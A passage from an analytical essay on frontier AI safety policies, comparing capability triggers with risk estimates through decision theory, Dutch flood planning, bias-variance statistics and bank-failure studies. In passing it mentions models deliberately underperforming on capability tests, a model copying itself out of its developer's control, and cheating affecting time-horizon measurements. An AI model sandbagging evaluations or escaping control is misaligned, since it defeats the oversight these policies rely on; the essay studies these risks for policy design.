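To include the missed ability on the list but not the epidemic caused by filters, the developer has to call the first plausible and the second implausible. These are judgments of likelihood, so critics can reply that choosing a policy this way only moves the probabilities to an earlier step, where they are harder to see.

This is largely true, but a yes-or-no judgment requires less knowledge than a numerical probability. A developer can be confident that tests sometimes miss abilities, because this has happened, without knowing how often. The drawback is that a future counts either in full or not at all, so minimax regret gives a barely plausible future the same weight as one that is more likely than not.

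Robust satisficing means choosing the policy that does well in the widest range of futures, so it requires a way to measure that range as well as a list of futures. Suppose a policy does well if its regret is at most 10. In the table, the trigger does well in A and B, and permanent safeguards do well in B and C, so they tie. If we split C in two, according to whether the testers used poor tools or the model underperformed on purpose, permanent safeguards win by three futures to two. If we split A instead, the trigger wins. Counting the futures equally amounts to giving them equal probabilities, so whoever divides them up is also assigning probabilities.

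Mogensen and Thorstad consider this objection in detail. They examine a version of robust satisficing that considers every set of probabilities the evidence allows, instead of single futures. We can imagine these sets as members of a committee. Each member approves every policy whose expected results are good enough by her own probabilities, and the policy with the most approvals wins. This avoids relying on a single best guess, which may favor a policy that looks catastrophic by other probabilities just as consistent with the evidence. It also keeps the most pessimistic member from deciding the outcome alone, as she would under maximin.

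But "most approval" again requires measuring shares of the committee. If exactly one member had the right probabilities, a group's share of the committee would be the chance that it included that member. The analyst could then average everyone's probabilities into a single probability for each future, which the method was supposed to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that when the evidence is too thin to single out one set of probabilities, no member is the right one, so the shares are not chances. They aren't sure how persuasive this is, partly because researchers in the field often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there are right ones to know.

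They also concede that the answer doesn't work when analysts count futures, as users of robust decision making usually do, because exactly one future will happen. Whether the tests have missed a dangerous ability is also a fact about the model, with one right answer. Their reply therefore offers little help with future C, the gap that hurts the trigger most.

A more practical way to deal with the objection is to admit the probabilities and work backward. Robalino and Lempert mapped the probabilities under which each climate policy would come out ahead, and we can do the same for the table. Let p be the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, and m the share of such abilities that the tests miss. The average cost is 2 + 40p + 60pm under the trigger and 30 + 10p with permanent safeguards. The trigger is therefore cheaper when

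m < (28 − 30p) / 60p

If the model is as likely as not to have the ability, the trigger is cheaper as long as the tests miss fewer than 43% of such abilities. If p is 80%, they can miss only about 8%. Above about 93%, permanent safeguards are cheaper even with perfect tests, because the developer would almost certainly have to add them anyway. A developer doesn't need exact values of p and m, only enough evidence to tell which policy is cheaper. With these figures, a developer that expects its next model to cross the threshold should put the safeguards in place instead of continuing to argue about the test results. Anthropic did something similar with its biological safeguards in May 2025.

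The calculation still requires a rough guess about the number of attackers, because the harm of 100 now has to be an average over futures with many attackers and futures with none. But most of the argument is now about how often tests miss abilities, which is easier to check.

### What counts as good enough

Anyone who uses robust satisficing must also decide what counts as good enough. Users of robust decision making usually call a policy good enough if it has low regret, meaning that it does nearly as well as the best policy available. Mogensen and Thorstad object that whether a policy is good enough then depends on which other policies are being considered.

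Minimax regret has the same weakness. Suppose the developer in the earlier example could also restrict its model to companies that defend computer networks. This would cost 100 in lost benefits, but if the model had a dangerous hacking ability, the defenders would recover 90 of that by using the model to find and fix flaws. The new policy therefore costs 100 in A and 10 in B. Its largest regret is 100, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But it reduces the lowest possible cost in B from 40 to 10, which raises the trigger's largest regret from 2 to 32. The largest regret for permanent safeguards stays at 30, so they become the rule's choice, although neither they nor the trigger costs any more than before.

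Political scientists call this the spoiler effect, in which a candidate who can't win changes who wins. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed threshold, such as the limit of 50. With that limit, the trigger and permanent safeguards both remain good enough in A and B whatever other policies someone adds. Their other reason is that if unstoppable runaway warming were about to make the planet uninhabitable, every policy would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

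The same reasoning applies to an AI company that says its rivals would have released an equally dangerous model anyway. The company's release might look nearly harmless when measured by regret, but the situation would be unacceptable under a fixed limit, whoever caused it, even if the company might be unable to change it alone. Defenders of triggers who rely on robustness should therefore state which outcome they consider unacceptable. Using a trigger still requires that decision, which resembles deciding how much harm is acceptable when setting a risk threshold.

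Mogensen and Thorstad compare robust satisficing to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. They argue that approval voting avoids the vote-splitting that occurs when each person votes for only one candidate. But they acknowledge that other voting methods may be better still, and some of those need no standard of "good enough".

Other critics doubt that such methods are as new as they appear. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, a website critical of a related approach called info-gap decision theory, complains that some self-described experts on uncertainty don't know Wald's maximin or worst-case analysis. That complaint has some force here too, because requiring a policy to be good enough in every admitted future means testing its worst case against a limit, even if the vocabulary is new. The trigger fails that test once C is on the list.

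### A signal and a prepared action

So far, the developer has chosen a policy once and kept it. Planners who work under deep uncertainty often prefer a policy that changes as they learn more. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) explains how to design one. Planners define success, then estimate the conditions under which each possible action would no longer achieve it, called the action's *tipping point*. They arrange the actions into sequences, or pathways, that switch to a new action before the old one fails. They also choose *signposts* to monitor and *triggers*, the values of those signposts at which a prepared action begins.

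Haasnoot and colleagues tried this on the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands. Climate change could bring drier summers and increase farmers' need for water. The team judged that the existing plan would probably suffice for about 30 years and that small improvements could add another ten. Later, the government could raise the lake by 10 centimeters with its existing infrastructure, or by 60 or 110 centimeters if it rebuilt parts of the system. It could also encourage crops that tolerate salt or drought. A large rise would not be necessary before about 2080, so the government could postpone that decision as long as it kept the option open, for example by requiring that new buildings outside the dikes could adapt to higher water.

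A capability trigger has the same form. The capability evaluation is the signpost, the capability threshold is the value that sets off the response, and the safeguards are the prepared action. The threshold is meant to mark the tipping point at which ordinary precautions stop being enough. The Dutch plan did not require the probability of each climate scenario, and the date of a tipping point only had to be roughly right. This supports the defenders of triggers, who want to prepare for a dangerous ability without first agreeing on when it will arrive or how many people will misuse it.

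The Dutch case also supports monitoring a model's abilities. Haasnoot and colleagues warn that peak river flows are a poor signpost for climate change, because they vary so much naturally that a trend takes a long time to show. Sea level, population and land use change gradually and are easier to follow. For AI, deaths from engineered epidemics would be an even worse signpost than peak flows, since planners hope never to see any. A model's abilities are more like sea level, but measured abilities can jump when someone finds better tools, and a model could deliberately underperform on tests.

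Two other warnings from the Dutch planners apply to AI with little change. The first is that most actions take time to carry out, so the signal has to come well before the tipping point. Karnofsky criticized Anthropic's old policy partly for this reason, because he expected its models to need protection against theft sooner than the company could build it without a pause. Even if the tests are accurate, a trigger is badly placed if it gives less warning than its safeguards take to put in place. The second is that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, so nobody can tell whether an action has succeeded. AI thresholds that depend on whether a model "significantly" helps a novice have the same defect.

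Keeping options open matters too. A developer that publishes a model's files can't later add filters to the copies that other people have downloaded, so it gives up most of the ways it could respond to a later signal.

Haasnoot and colleagues offered their case only as an illustration. They relied on expert judgment and earlier results because no fast enough model of the delta existed. No one has yet been able to observe whether the plan works, because its main decisions are decades away.

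### Signals from outside the company

In the example, the trigger did badly in future C because the tests missed the ability and the developer had no other signal to act on. An adaptive plan would include a second signal. Suppose the developer also watches for signs that people are misusing its model, which adds 3 to the total, and has the safeguards ready to switch on. If the signs appear after 20 units of harm, the total in future C is 2 + 3 + 20 + 30 + 10 = 65 instead of 102. The largest regret over A, B and C falls from 62 to 25, below the 30 for permanent safeguards.

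The improvement depends on how quickly the harm builds up. If more than 25 units of harm occur before anyone notices, permanent safeguards are better again. Cybercrime could be noticed in time, because losses accumulate over many attacks. With an engineered epidemic, the first clear sign could be the outbreak itself, when switching on filters would be too late. A useful outside signal would have to come earlier, perhaps from companies that sell synthetic DNA and notice suspicious orders.

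*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' policies lack this part of an adaptive plan. Mengesha credits the policies with clear triggers inside each company, but finds them "weak at global adaptability". They have few signals from outside, no triggers for harms that cross domains, and no agreed responses if prevention fails. His examples include a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, and a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. A company whose policy treats biology, hacking and autonomy separately might not know which of its rules applied.

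Mengesha's account of the policies relies on versions from 2023 to 2025, and some details are out of date. He describes firm commitments to halt or withhold a model without the required safeguards, but Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause, which widens the gap he describes. OpenAI strengthened its procedures after the attack on Hugging Face, so at least part of its response came from experience rather than an existing plan.

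Anthropic's policy does take one outside signal into account, since its commitment to delay a highly capable model depends on whether competitors are close behind. But this signal can only release the company from a delay. Mengesha makes the same complaint about the escape clause in Anthropic's old policy. He considers it the right kind of rule, conditional and public, but one used only to relax a commitment when it could also have been used to prepare a better response.

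His remedy is a *Scenario Response Registry*. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises, and AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file plans for responding to them. Each plan would list the signal for action, the steps the participant would take and the resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and the participants would rehearse them. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if their signal appeared and they did nothing.

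The proposal suits deep uncertainty because organizations that can't agree on the probability of a crisis may still tell one another what they would do in one. Mengesha supports it with experiments on climate cooperation, in which players stopped investing enough to prevent a catastrophe when they didn't know where the danger threshold lay. AI developers are in a similar position, though their situation is less clear than a game with known rules. Knowing how others would respond might make each company more willing to bear its share of the cost.

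He acknowledges that companies could file impressive plans that they can't or don't intend to carry out, and that everyone might mistake the filing for preparation. He also acknowledges that rivals and governments have reasons to hide what they know. He expects cooperation to start within single countries, between pairs of allies or among a few laboratories, and he doesn't claim that the registry could guarantee anything without enforcement.

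The registry could also help with the problem shown in the table. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios, so a developer could no longer make its policy look robust by leaving out the futures in which the policy fails. Mengesha expects companies to press for a narrow range of threats and agencies to press for a wide one that expands their authority. Under that pressure, the panel would have to decide whether a missed ability or an epidemic worsened by filters is plausible enough to plan for.

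## When a simple rule does better than an estimate

Premise 4 supports capability triggers on grounds of caution, because they do acceptably well in many possible futures. Premise 5 is the bolder claim that, when data are scarce, a rule based on one fact may be more accurate than an estimate based on all the available facts. If so, even a developer who isn't especially worried about catastrophe should prefer the trigger.

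### Steady errors and erratic ones

The claim comes from statistics. Imagine that many analysts estimate the same quantity, each from a different sample of data. *Bias* is the gap between their average answer and the truth. *Variance* measures how widely their answers scatter around that average. The average squared error of their answers is

mean squared error = bias² + variance + noise

where noise is the part that no method can remove. Detailed models usually have less bias, because they can match complicated patterns, but more variance, because they also match accidents in the sample.

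Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to random samples of 30 days. More flexible curves fit the sampled days more closely, but a fairly simple curve best predicted the other days, and predictions got worse as curves became more flexible than that. In a second example they chose the true pattern themselves, so they could measure bias and variance separately. A curve too simple to match that pattern still predicted better than a very flexible one with no bias.

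The same thing can happen with estimates of risk. These can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so we measure errors in powers of ten, and an estimate ten times too high or too low has an error of 1. Suppose an analyst's risk estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 1.5. A developer that uses a capability trigger never states a risk, but in effect it treats all models with a given ability as equally dangerous. Suppose the risk this implies is always about ten times too high, or always about ten times too low, with a standard deviation of 0.3. These figures are invented, and the table leaves out noise because it affects both methods equally.

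| Method | Bias | Standard deviation | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 32-fold |
| Capability trigger | 1 | 0.3 | 1.09 | 11-fold |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 8-fold |

The trigger beats the estimate here, and would do so until the estimate's standard deviation fell below about 1.04, a factor of 11. Real estimates could be on either side of that value. In the earlier example of a harm with five steps, independent errors made the total uncertain by a factor of 12, so the estimate and the trigger would be almost tied. A correlation of one-half between the errors raised that factor to 70, which gives a squared error of 3.4, three times the trigger's.

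The forecasts of a human-caused epidemic are even more scattered. The middle half of Parry and colleagues' respondents covered a 200-fold range, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 if their answers follow a bell curve on this scale. A company that relied on one of these forecasters, picked at random, would do worse than the trigger in the table. If it averaged all 77, and their errors were independent apart from any bias they shared, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.2 and nearly all the remaining error would come from that bias. The average would then be much like the trigger, steady but with an unknown bias. So the statistical argument is strong against relying on one person's estimate and much weaker against relying on a pooled one.

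The last row of the table is a bigger problem for premise 5, because averaging the estimate with the trigger's implied figure does better than using either alone, provided their errors are independent. Statisticians do something similar when they shrink the weights in a model toward zero. As Gigerenzer and Brighton point out, this adds bias but often improves predictions, because it removes even more variance. A Bayesian who starts with a sensible credence and lets weak data move it only a little gets the same benefit. The bias-variance result is therefore an argument against estimates made by taking thin data at face value, which some methods of estimation already avoid.

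The table also makes the trigger look better than it is, in two ways. First, a standard deviation of 0.3 means that evaluators can measure the ability to within a factor of two, but METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than 20-fold depending on how cheating was treated. Second, the trigger's bias may change. A threshold that was exactly right for one attempted attack every five years would understate the risk 50-fold if there were ten attempts a year. That is a bias of 1.7 and a squared error of about 3, which is worse than the erratic estimate's.

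### Schools, cities and portfolios

Simple rules have beaten elaborate ones in many tests with real data. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a comparison across 20 data sets, in which three methods were used to predict which of two things would score higher, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Multiple regression calculated the best weight for each clue. *Tallying* counted the clues on each side with equal weight. *Take-the-best* started with the most reliable clue and stopped at the first one that distinguished the two schools. Regression fitted the known cases best, but both simple rules did better on new ones. Take-the-best used 2.4 clues on average, while the other two methods used 7.7.

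Nick Chater and colleagues challenged this in 2003. They asked which of two cities was larger and compared take-the-best with a neural network and other flexible methods. Take-the-best matched or beat them when it learned from up to about 40% of the cities, but lost when it had more. Brighton replied that they had tested the methods partly on the cities they had trained them on, which favors methods that memorize. When he used only new cities, take-the-best won at every sample size. It doesn't always win, however. Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed a case with unrelated clues in which it lost to a version of itself that checks how the clues overlap. (A critical reply, *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011), disputes that most people actually think with such rules, but that has no bearing on how accurate the rules are.)

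Investment allows a cleaner comparison because the results come in every month. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for showing how to choose the best mix of assets given their expected returns and how they move together, but he split his own retirement savings equally. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared equal splitting with 14 optimizing models on seven datasets. Each month, the models used the previous ten years of returns to choose the next month's portfolio. None was consistently better than an equal split, because errors in their estimates more than offset the gains from optimizing. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that equal splitting ranked first of 15 strategies on one measure of risk-adjusted return and fifth on another.

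Researchers still dispute this result. Optimizers have improved since, partly by no longer predicting returns and only minimizing risk, and the finance researcher Li lists 13 strategies that proponents claim beat the equal split. He also warns that a strategy can look good by luck on a few data sets. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the original comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and found that the equal split is still hard to beat.

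Equal splitting succeeds by using a constant in place of quantities that nobody can estimate well. A capability trigger does the same when it treats the number of attackers as constant.

### Predicting which banks would fail

Banking offers the closest precedent for a regulator choosing between a simple threshold and an estimate of risk. A bank's *leverage ratio* is its owners' money as a share of all its assets, with a dollar of government bonds counting as much as a dollar of risky loans. The risk-weighted ratio counts safer assets for less, so it should better show which banks are in danger.

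Haldane and Madouros (2012) tested both ratios for the Bank of England in *The dog and the frisbee*. Of about 100 banks with more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006, 37 later failed or needed a government rescue. On average, the leverage ratios of these 37 had been 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a statistically significant gap, but their risk-weighted ratios had not been significantly different. In a group of 45 banks, the market value of a bank's shares divided by its unweighted assets explained about ten times as much of the pattern of failures as the main official risk-weighted ratio.

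This is good evidence for the leverage ratio, but weaker evidence than it seems against complex models. At the end of 2006, Basel II had not yet taken effect, and most risk weights for loans were still the broad ones from Basel I, which had only five levels. So the leverage ratio was mostly outperforming another simple rule, one based on bad guesses about which assets were safe. The date also rules out banks' later understatement of their default estimates as an explanation, although banks were already using their own models of trading losses.

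Haldane and Madouros then ran the same test on about 8,500 US banks, most of them small, of which 442 failed. This time the risk-weighted ratio significantly predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. They offer two explanations. The US already had a minimum leverage ratio, so banks may have met it while buying riskier assets, which would have made the ratio a worse warning sign. Or small banks may be simple enough that risk weights work for them. In *The leverage ratio*, a post on a Bank of England staff blog, Smith (2020) reports that a later leverage requirement does not seem to have caused excessive risk-taking. That counts somewhat against the first explanation, though the banks and the rules were different.

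For the small banks, Haldane and Madouros also measured how much data a more complicated formula needs. Their formula weighted five standard indicators, including capital, profits and cash reserves, and they tested its predictions of failure on banks not used to fit it. When fitted to samples of 100 banks, it did worse than each indicator on its own, and worse even than assuming the same probability of failure for every bank. With 1,000 banks it did better than the constant probability but still worse than a single indicator, the share of assets held in cash and similar forms. Since about one bank in 19 failed, a sample of 100 would contain about five failures, which was too few to set five weights.

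In another experiment, they generated artificial stock prices from a known formula and asked how well investors could predict the size of price swings. With less than about two years of daily prices, investors did better with a formula that was too simple than with the correct one, because they still had to estimate the correct one's parameters. The correct formula did better only after about 400 years of data. Similarly, a more realistic model of a bioweapon attack may not give a better estimate, because an analyst who lists every step correctly may still have too little evidence to put numbers on them.

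Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021) reached similar conclusions in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, a longer study of large banks in several countries. Simple indicators often predicted failures in the financial crisis better than complicated ones. Simple methods were also sometimes better for calculating how much capital banks need, especially when there was little data or when extreme losses were fairly common. But when the team combined several indicators, short decision trees predicted failures only about as well as regressions. The team recommends simple methods as a complement to complex ones. Haldane and Madouros drew on early results from two of its members, Gigerenzer and Sujit Kapadia, so the two studies are not independent.

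### Whether triggers meet the conditions

In these studies, simple rules do better when data are scarce for the number of quantities to estimate. Early work found that tallying beat regression when there were ten or fewer cases for each clue. Simple rules also do well when outcomes are hard to predict, because flexible methods then fit more noise. The same is true when the clues overlap, because ignoring one then loses little information.

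Engineered pandemics easily meet the first two conditions, since there are no cases to learn from. Overlap is more doubtful, because a model's uplift is a poor guide to how many people want to kill or how carefully DNA sellers check their orders. A very capable model might attract more attackers, but otherwise a trigger based on uplift doesn't account for these facts, even indirectly.

The error from ignoring a fact depends on how much that fact actually varies. Suppose the number of serious attempts usually stays within a factor of 3 of some typical figure, and experts' estimates of it are off by a factor of 10. Always assuming the typical figure then gives a squared error of about 0.2 (in log10 units), compared with 1 for following the experts. If the real number varied by a factor of 30, assuming the typical figure would give an error of 2.2, and following the experts would be better.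 Premise 5 is therefore most plausible for factors that are stable but hard to measure. The number of would-be bioterrorists may have been one of these until now. The number of cybercriminals probably isn't, because criminals move to whatever is profitable.

A simple rule also depends on someone knowing which clue to use and where to draw the line, which the tests take for granted. Take-the-best ranks clues by how often they have been right before. Haldane and Madouros concede that simple rules depend heavily on experience, as their own analysis shows. International regulators had settled on a minimum leverage ratio of 3%. Looking back at the crisis, they calculated that a minimum of about 4% would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms, and that the largest banks would have needed more than 7% to be safe from failure. They could calculate this because banks had failed. A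 developer that sets a capability threshold for weapons has no comparable record, so it could choose the right measure and still draw the line in the wrong place.

The developer also can't find out how biased its trigger is. In the table, the trigger beats the estimate only if its bias is less than about 1.5, or a factor of 30. Checking that would require knowing the true risk, and a developer who knew the true risk wouldn't need the trigger. The bias-variance result proves that a simple rule can be more accurate, but nobody has shown that this trigger is for catastrophic harms.

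Researchers have been able to test one link in the chain. In Active Site's laboratory trial, the models appeared to help novices less than their high scores on the virology test had suggested, though the trial was small. The experts who forecast the trial's result also overestimated the help. In this one available comparison, test scores and expert forecasts were about equally accurate, and both erred toward alarm.

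### Rules of thumb for institutions

In *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, David Thorstad, who wrote about robust decision making with Mogensen, argues that rules of thumb that suit individuals may not suit organizations. An organization has the resources for complicated calculations, and it can often gather evidence until its uncertainty shrinks and a rule of thumb loses its advantage. Evolution has shaped people's rules of thumb over millions of years, whereas an organization has only what it has learned. Members of a group may also struggle to agree on what counts as good enough. And the stakes are usually higher for organizations. Few people would buy an orchard the way they might sensibly pick an apple in a shop, by taking the first decent one. Thorstad accepts that simple rules can be right for high-stakes decisions if they are more accurate.

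Thorstad also discusses rules that companies make for themselves, such as Cisco's rule of buying only firms with at most 75 employees, at least three-quarters of them engineers. That rule may have worked well for Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, but it would make little sense for a restaurant chain. A capability trigger resembles Cisco's rule because it sets a sharp line for one type of decision. The success of leverage ratios or equal portfolios is therefore only weak evidence that a capability trigger will work.

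Thorstad does recommend one group of shortcuts, the methods for deep uncertainty, such as robust decision making. His example is the plan to protect London from flooding by the Thames for the next century. If the walls were too low, historic districts would flood, and if they were too high, the city would waste billions of pounds. Climate models couldn't predict local conditions that far ahead, so the planners supplemented the usual calculations of expected costs with some of these newer methods. Thorstad notes that the usual calculations have a mixed record on problems like this, so planners who avoid shortcuts won't necessarily get a good estimate.

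This helps defenders of triggers to some extent, because if Thorstad is right, a company that can't estimate probabilities isn't irrational to decide without them. But robust decision making simulates thousands of futures and so uses far more information than a trigger does. It therefore supports stress-testing a trigger, but not trusting one because it is simple. The method also can't supply the missing outcomes. Thorstad's point that organizations can rely only on what they have learned is a problem for triggers, since no developer has learned anything from a catastrophe.

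Developers could learn from smaller harms, such as cybercrime. An outside body could record each new model's scores on hacking tests and a full risk estimate of the kind SaferAI makes, then compare both with the losses that victims report over the next year. After enough models, it would know which was the better predictor. But it should hesitate to apply the answer to engineered pandemics, since the better predictor for the largest banks was the worse one for small banks.

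## The objection that triggers hide their judgments

Nobody has shown that capability triggers are more accurate than estimates of catastrophic risk, but their defenders can still argue that a trigger spares a developer from guessing how likely a catastrophe is. Critics reply that the developer has guessed anyway, because someone decided that one ability calls for safeguards and a slightly weaker one doesn't. That decision makes sense only if the danger is large enough to justify the safeguards.

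### The probability inside a trigger

Suppose safeguards cost K a year and would remove a share e of the expected harm from a catastrophe that would cost society L. Let p be the yearly probability that a model with the dangerous ability leads to that catastrophe if nobody adds safeguards. The safeguards then save e × p × L a year on average, so they are worthwhile only if

p > K / (eL)

If safeguards cost $50 million a year and would prevent half the expected harm from a $100 billion catastrophe, they break even when the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% ($50 million divided by $50 billion). A developer that adds these safeguards to every model past a capability threshold acts as though the probability is above 0.1%, even if nobody at the company has done the calculation. This is the Bayesian argument about release decisions, applied to a standing rule.

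The table changes one assumption at a time. All the figures are invented.

| Assumption | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.1% |
| The catastrophe would cost $10 trillion | 0.001% |
| The catastrophe would cost $1 billion | 10% |
| Safeguards cost $500 million, counting the honest researchers they block | 1% |
| Safeguards prevent a twentieth of the harm instead of half | 1% |
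| The company counts only the 1% of the harm that it would have to pay for | 10% |

The last row matters because the company pays much of the cost of the safeguards, while most of the harm would fall on other people. Two developers could publish identical triggers and disagree about everything in the table, and a reader who knows only the trigger couldn't tell what either believes.

Developers have more or less granted that a trigger contains a risk judgment. In the March 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic defined a capability threshold as a level of ability that signals "a meaningful increase in the level of risk" under existing safeguards. It described the required safeguards as meant to bring that risk down to acceptable levels and said it had weighed risks against benefits, but it didn't say what level was acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling,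 Murray and colleagues, 2025) agrees with the critics that a developer that states no maximum acceptable risk still sets one through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders then have trouble examining it.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, comes close to the break-even formula when he says that companies should aim for the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". He is also "pretty uncertain" whether making Anthropic's filters so hard to get around was worth the energy it took. The filters were the old policy's clearest success, yet one of the people who know that policy best is unsure whether they passed the break-even test, and the trigger would not help him find out.

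Critics can object that outsiders can't examine a judgment nobody has stated, that the people who made it can't learn from its errors, and that a company with several unstated judgments may be strict about one hazard and lax about another.

### Scrutiny

The most detailed demand for openness concerns the tests. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers publish the assumptions behind their capability evaluations, justify them, and submit the justifications to outside experts. For a model that already exists, they list three assumptions:

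- The evaluators have considered every way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous task.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

They list seven more for models a developer has not yet trained. Three of these apply the same ideas to future dangers and to the precursor abilities that are supposed to give warning of them. The other four are that a dangerous ability never appears without its precursors, that the gap between them is wide enough for evaluators to notice, that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, and that they can forecast accurately from what they track.

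As in their paper on the limits of evaluations, Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about human misuse than about AI systems acting on their own. For the latter, they see no clear way to justify even the first list. They also say nobody can at present robustly justify the assumption about the gap. Yet they would stop development whenever a developer's justification is inadequate. Applied strictly, that would halt work on any model that might be dangerous on its own, which is a much bigger demand than publishing a list. A developer can reasonably resist the halt but has no good excuse for withholding the list, except where publishing it would help an attacker, an exception Barnett and Thiergart allow.

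Their remedy also reintroduces a probability. They want development of high-risk systems to go ahead only if reviewers judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability", but they give no figure.

A developer could meet their demand and still not answer the critics' main question. All ten assumptions are about whether the tests would reveal a dangerous ability, now or in the next model, and none covers how likely the ability is to lead to harm, how much harm is tolerable, or how well the safeguards work. A developer could prove that its tests are perfect without explaining why a model that "significantly" helps novices needs filters and one that helps them a little does not.

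Anthropic's March 2025 policy shows that a developer can explain its judgments without giving probabilities. To decide whether a model significantly helped people make weapons, the company would consider people with funding and up to a year but no expertise, and compare what they could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It required stronger safeguards for a model that gave such help because the model could greatly increase the number of people able to do damage with these weapons, and because it saw no clear reason to expect defenses to improve enough to compensate. In the earlier formula for added risk, these reasons concern the number of attempts and the chance that defenses fail, and a critic could dispute either one.

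The same policy does not set a specific threshold. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that it was uncertain how to choose one, and said it kept a confidential list of worrying abilities that it planned to share with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Secrecy is defensible because publishing the list might help someone build a weapon. But only the few bodies that receive the list can examine Anthropic's judgment, and the public has to trust that they do.

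This objection is therefore a good one against triggers published without reasons. It is weak against triggers in general, because a developer who uses an if-then rule can still write down why it chose the threshold.

### Correction

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI argue that predictions containing words like "significantly" are much harder to prove wrong, and therefore much less useful for improving a risk model. They are criticizing risk models written in words, but the argument also applies to thresholds. If a company declares that its model doesn't significantly help novices and a study later finds that it helps them somewhat, the company can say that it meant something else by "significantly", which leaves no established mistake to learn from.

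Anthropic could report lapses under its first policy because the policy set exact requirements. It called for evaluations every three months and a sixfold safety margin, or "scaling buffer", between the models Anthropic tested and the danger. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year and reported that its latest evaluations had finished three days late, and that in one domain it hadn't explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. It then extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin, explaining that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to say how large a margin it needed. That was a real correction, but it left the policy with fewer numbers. The next version required a model to be "sufficiently far below" the thresholds, and it seems harder to identify a lapse from that standard.

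In the same update, Anthropic also corrected a trigger that didn't involve probabilities. Its first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. Anthropic changed this threshold into a checkpoint that prompted further tests and faster preparation, because it had come to believe that the abilities it first had in mind didn't need the stronger safeguards. It also admitted that it had chosen the threshold partly to have something in place while it worked out the threats. Naming a specific ability and giving a reason for the threshold was enough for the company to find its mistake.

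Even if a developer stated its break-even probability, events would rarely correct its estimate of p. By the usual rule of thumb, ruling out a yearly probability of 0.1% takes about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and Murray and colleagues concede that there is very little data yet on harm from AI to check any risk model against. The other quantities are easier to check. A company knows roughly what its filters cost, and testers can measure how often attackers get past them. If they found that the filters prevent a twentieth of the harm instead of half, the break-even probability in the example would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The developer would then have to decide whether it still believed p was above the break-even probability or whether it needed better filters.

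The objection that hidden judgments are hard to correct is strong against vague wording, but a risk threshold can also be vague if it forbids "unacceptable" risk. The objection is a much weaker reason to prefer risk estimates to triggers, because triggers leave out the probability of harm, which is the quantity that experience corrects most slowly.

### Consistency

A developer with several triggers may hold different hazards to different standards without knowing it. Suppose the company in the example adds a trigger for hacking. The safeguards again cost $50 million and prevent half the harm, but the harm is $5 billion, so the break-even probability is 2%. That is twenty times the break-even probability for weapons, but the two are consistent, because the expected loss without safeguards is $100 million a year at each break-even point.

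Now suppose another team wrote the hacking threshold in words, and it happens to correspond to a probability of 20%. Just below that threshold, the company accepts an expected loss of nearly $1 billion a year from hacking, but no more than $100 million from weapons. A dollar spent on safeguards would then prevent ten times as much harm from hacking as from weapons. Some people would defend the difference because a society recovers more easily from many thefts than from one epidemic. But somebody has to make that argument, and here nobody knows that the difference exists.

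Some differences between companies are visible because the companies have put figures on the harm. Stelling and colleagues report that OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. If safeguards were equally costly and effective, the gap between the two dollar figures would change the break-even probability at least a hundredfold. Google DeepMind sets no risk acceptance criteria for AI systems that might pursue goals of their own, saying that its thresholds for them are exploratory.

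A developer can also give a reason for treating hazards differently. In March 2025, Anthropic had a firm threshold for weapons but had only placed hacking under continuing assessment. It said that by the time models had strong hacking abilities, there might be evidence that they didn't need stricter safeguards, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. For weapons, it had found no clear reason to expect defenders to catch up. One can disagree with this reasoning, particularly now that OpenAI has put Astra at its Critical level for hacking, but Anthropic compared the two hazards without using any probabilities.

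### Thresholds that moved

Policy changes are a good test of the three charges, because a reader who doesn't know the judgment behind a threshold can't tell why it changed. Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research several times.

| Version | What counted as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025, lower level | A model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic |
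| March 2025, higher level | The effective computing power behind the best model would grow as much in one year as in two average years between 2018 and 2024 |
| February 2026 | Only one level: a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same, with a clarification that "progress" meant AI capabilities overall, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or progress would double compared with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI |

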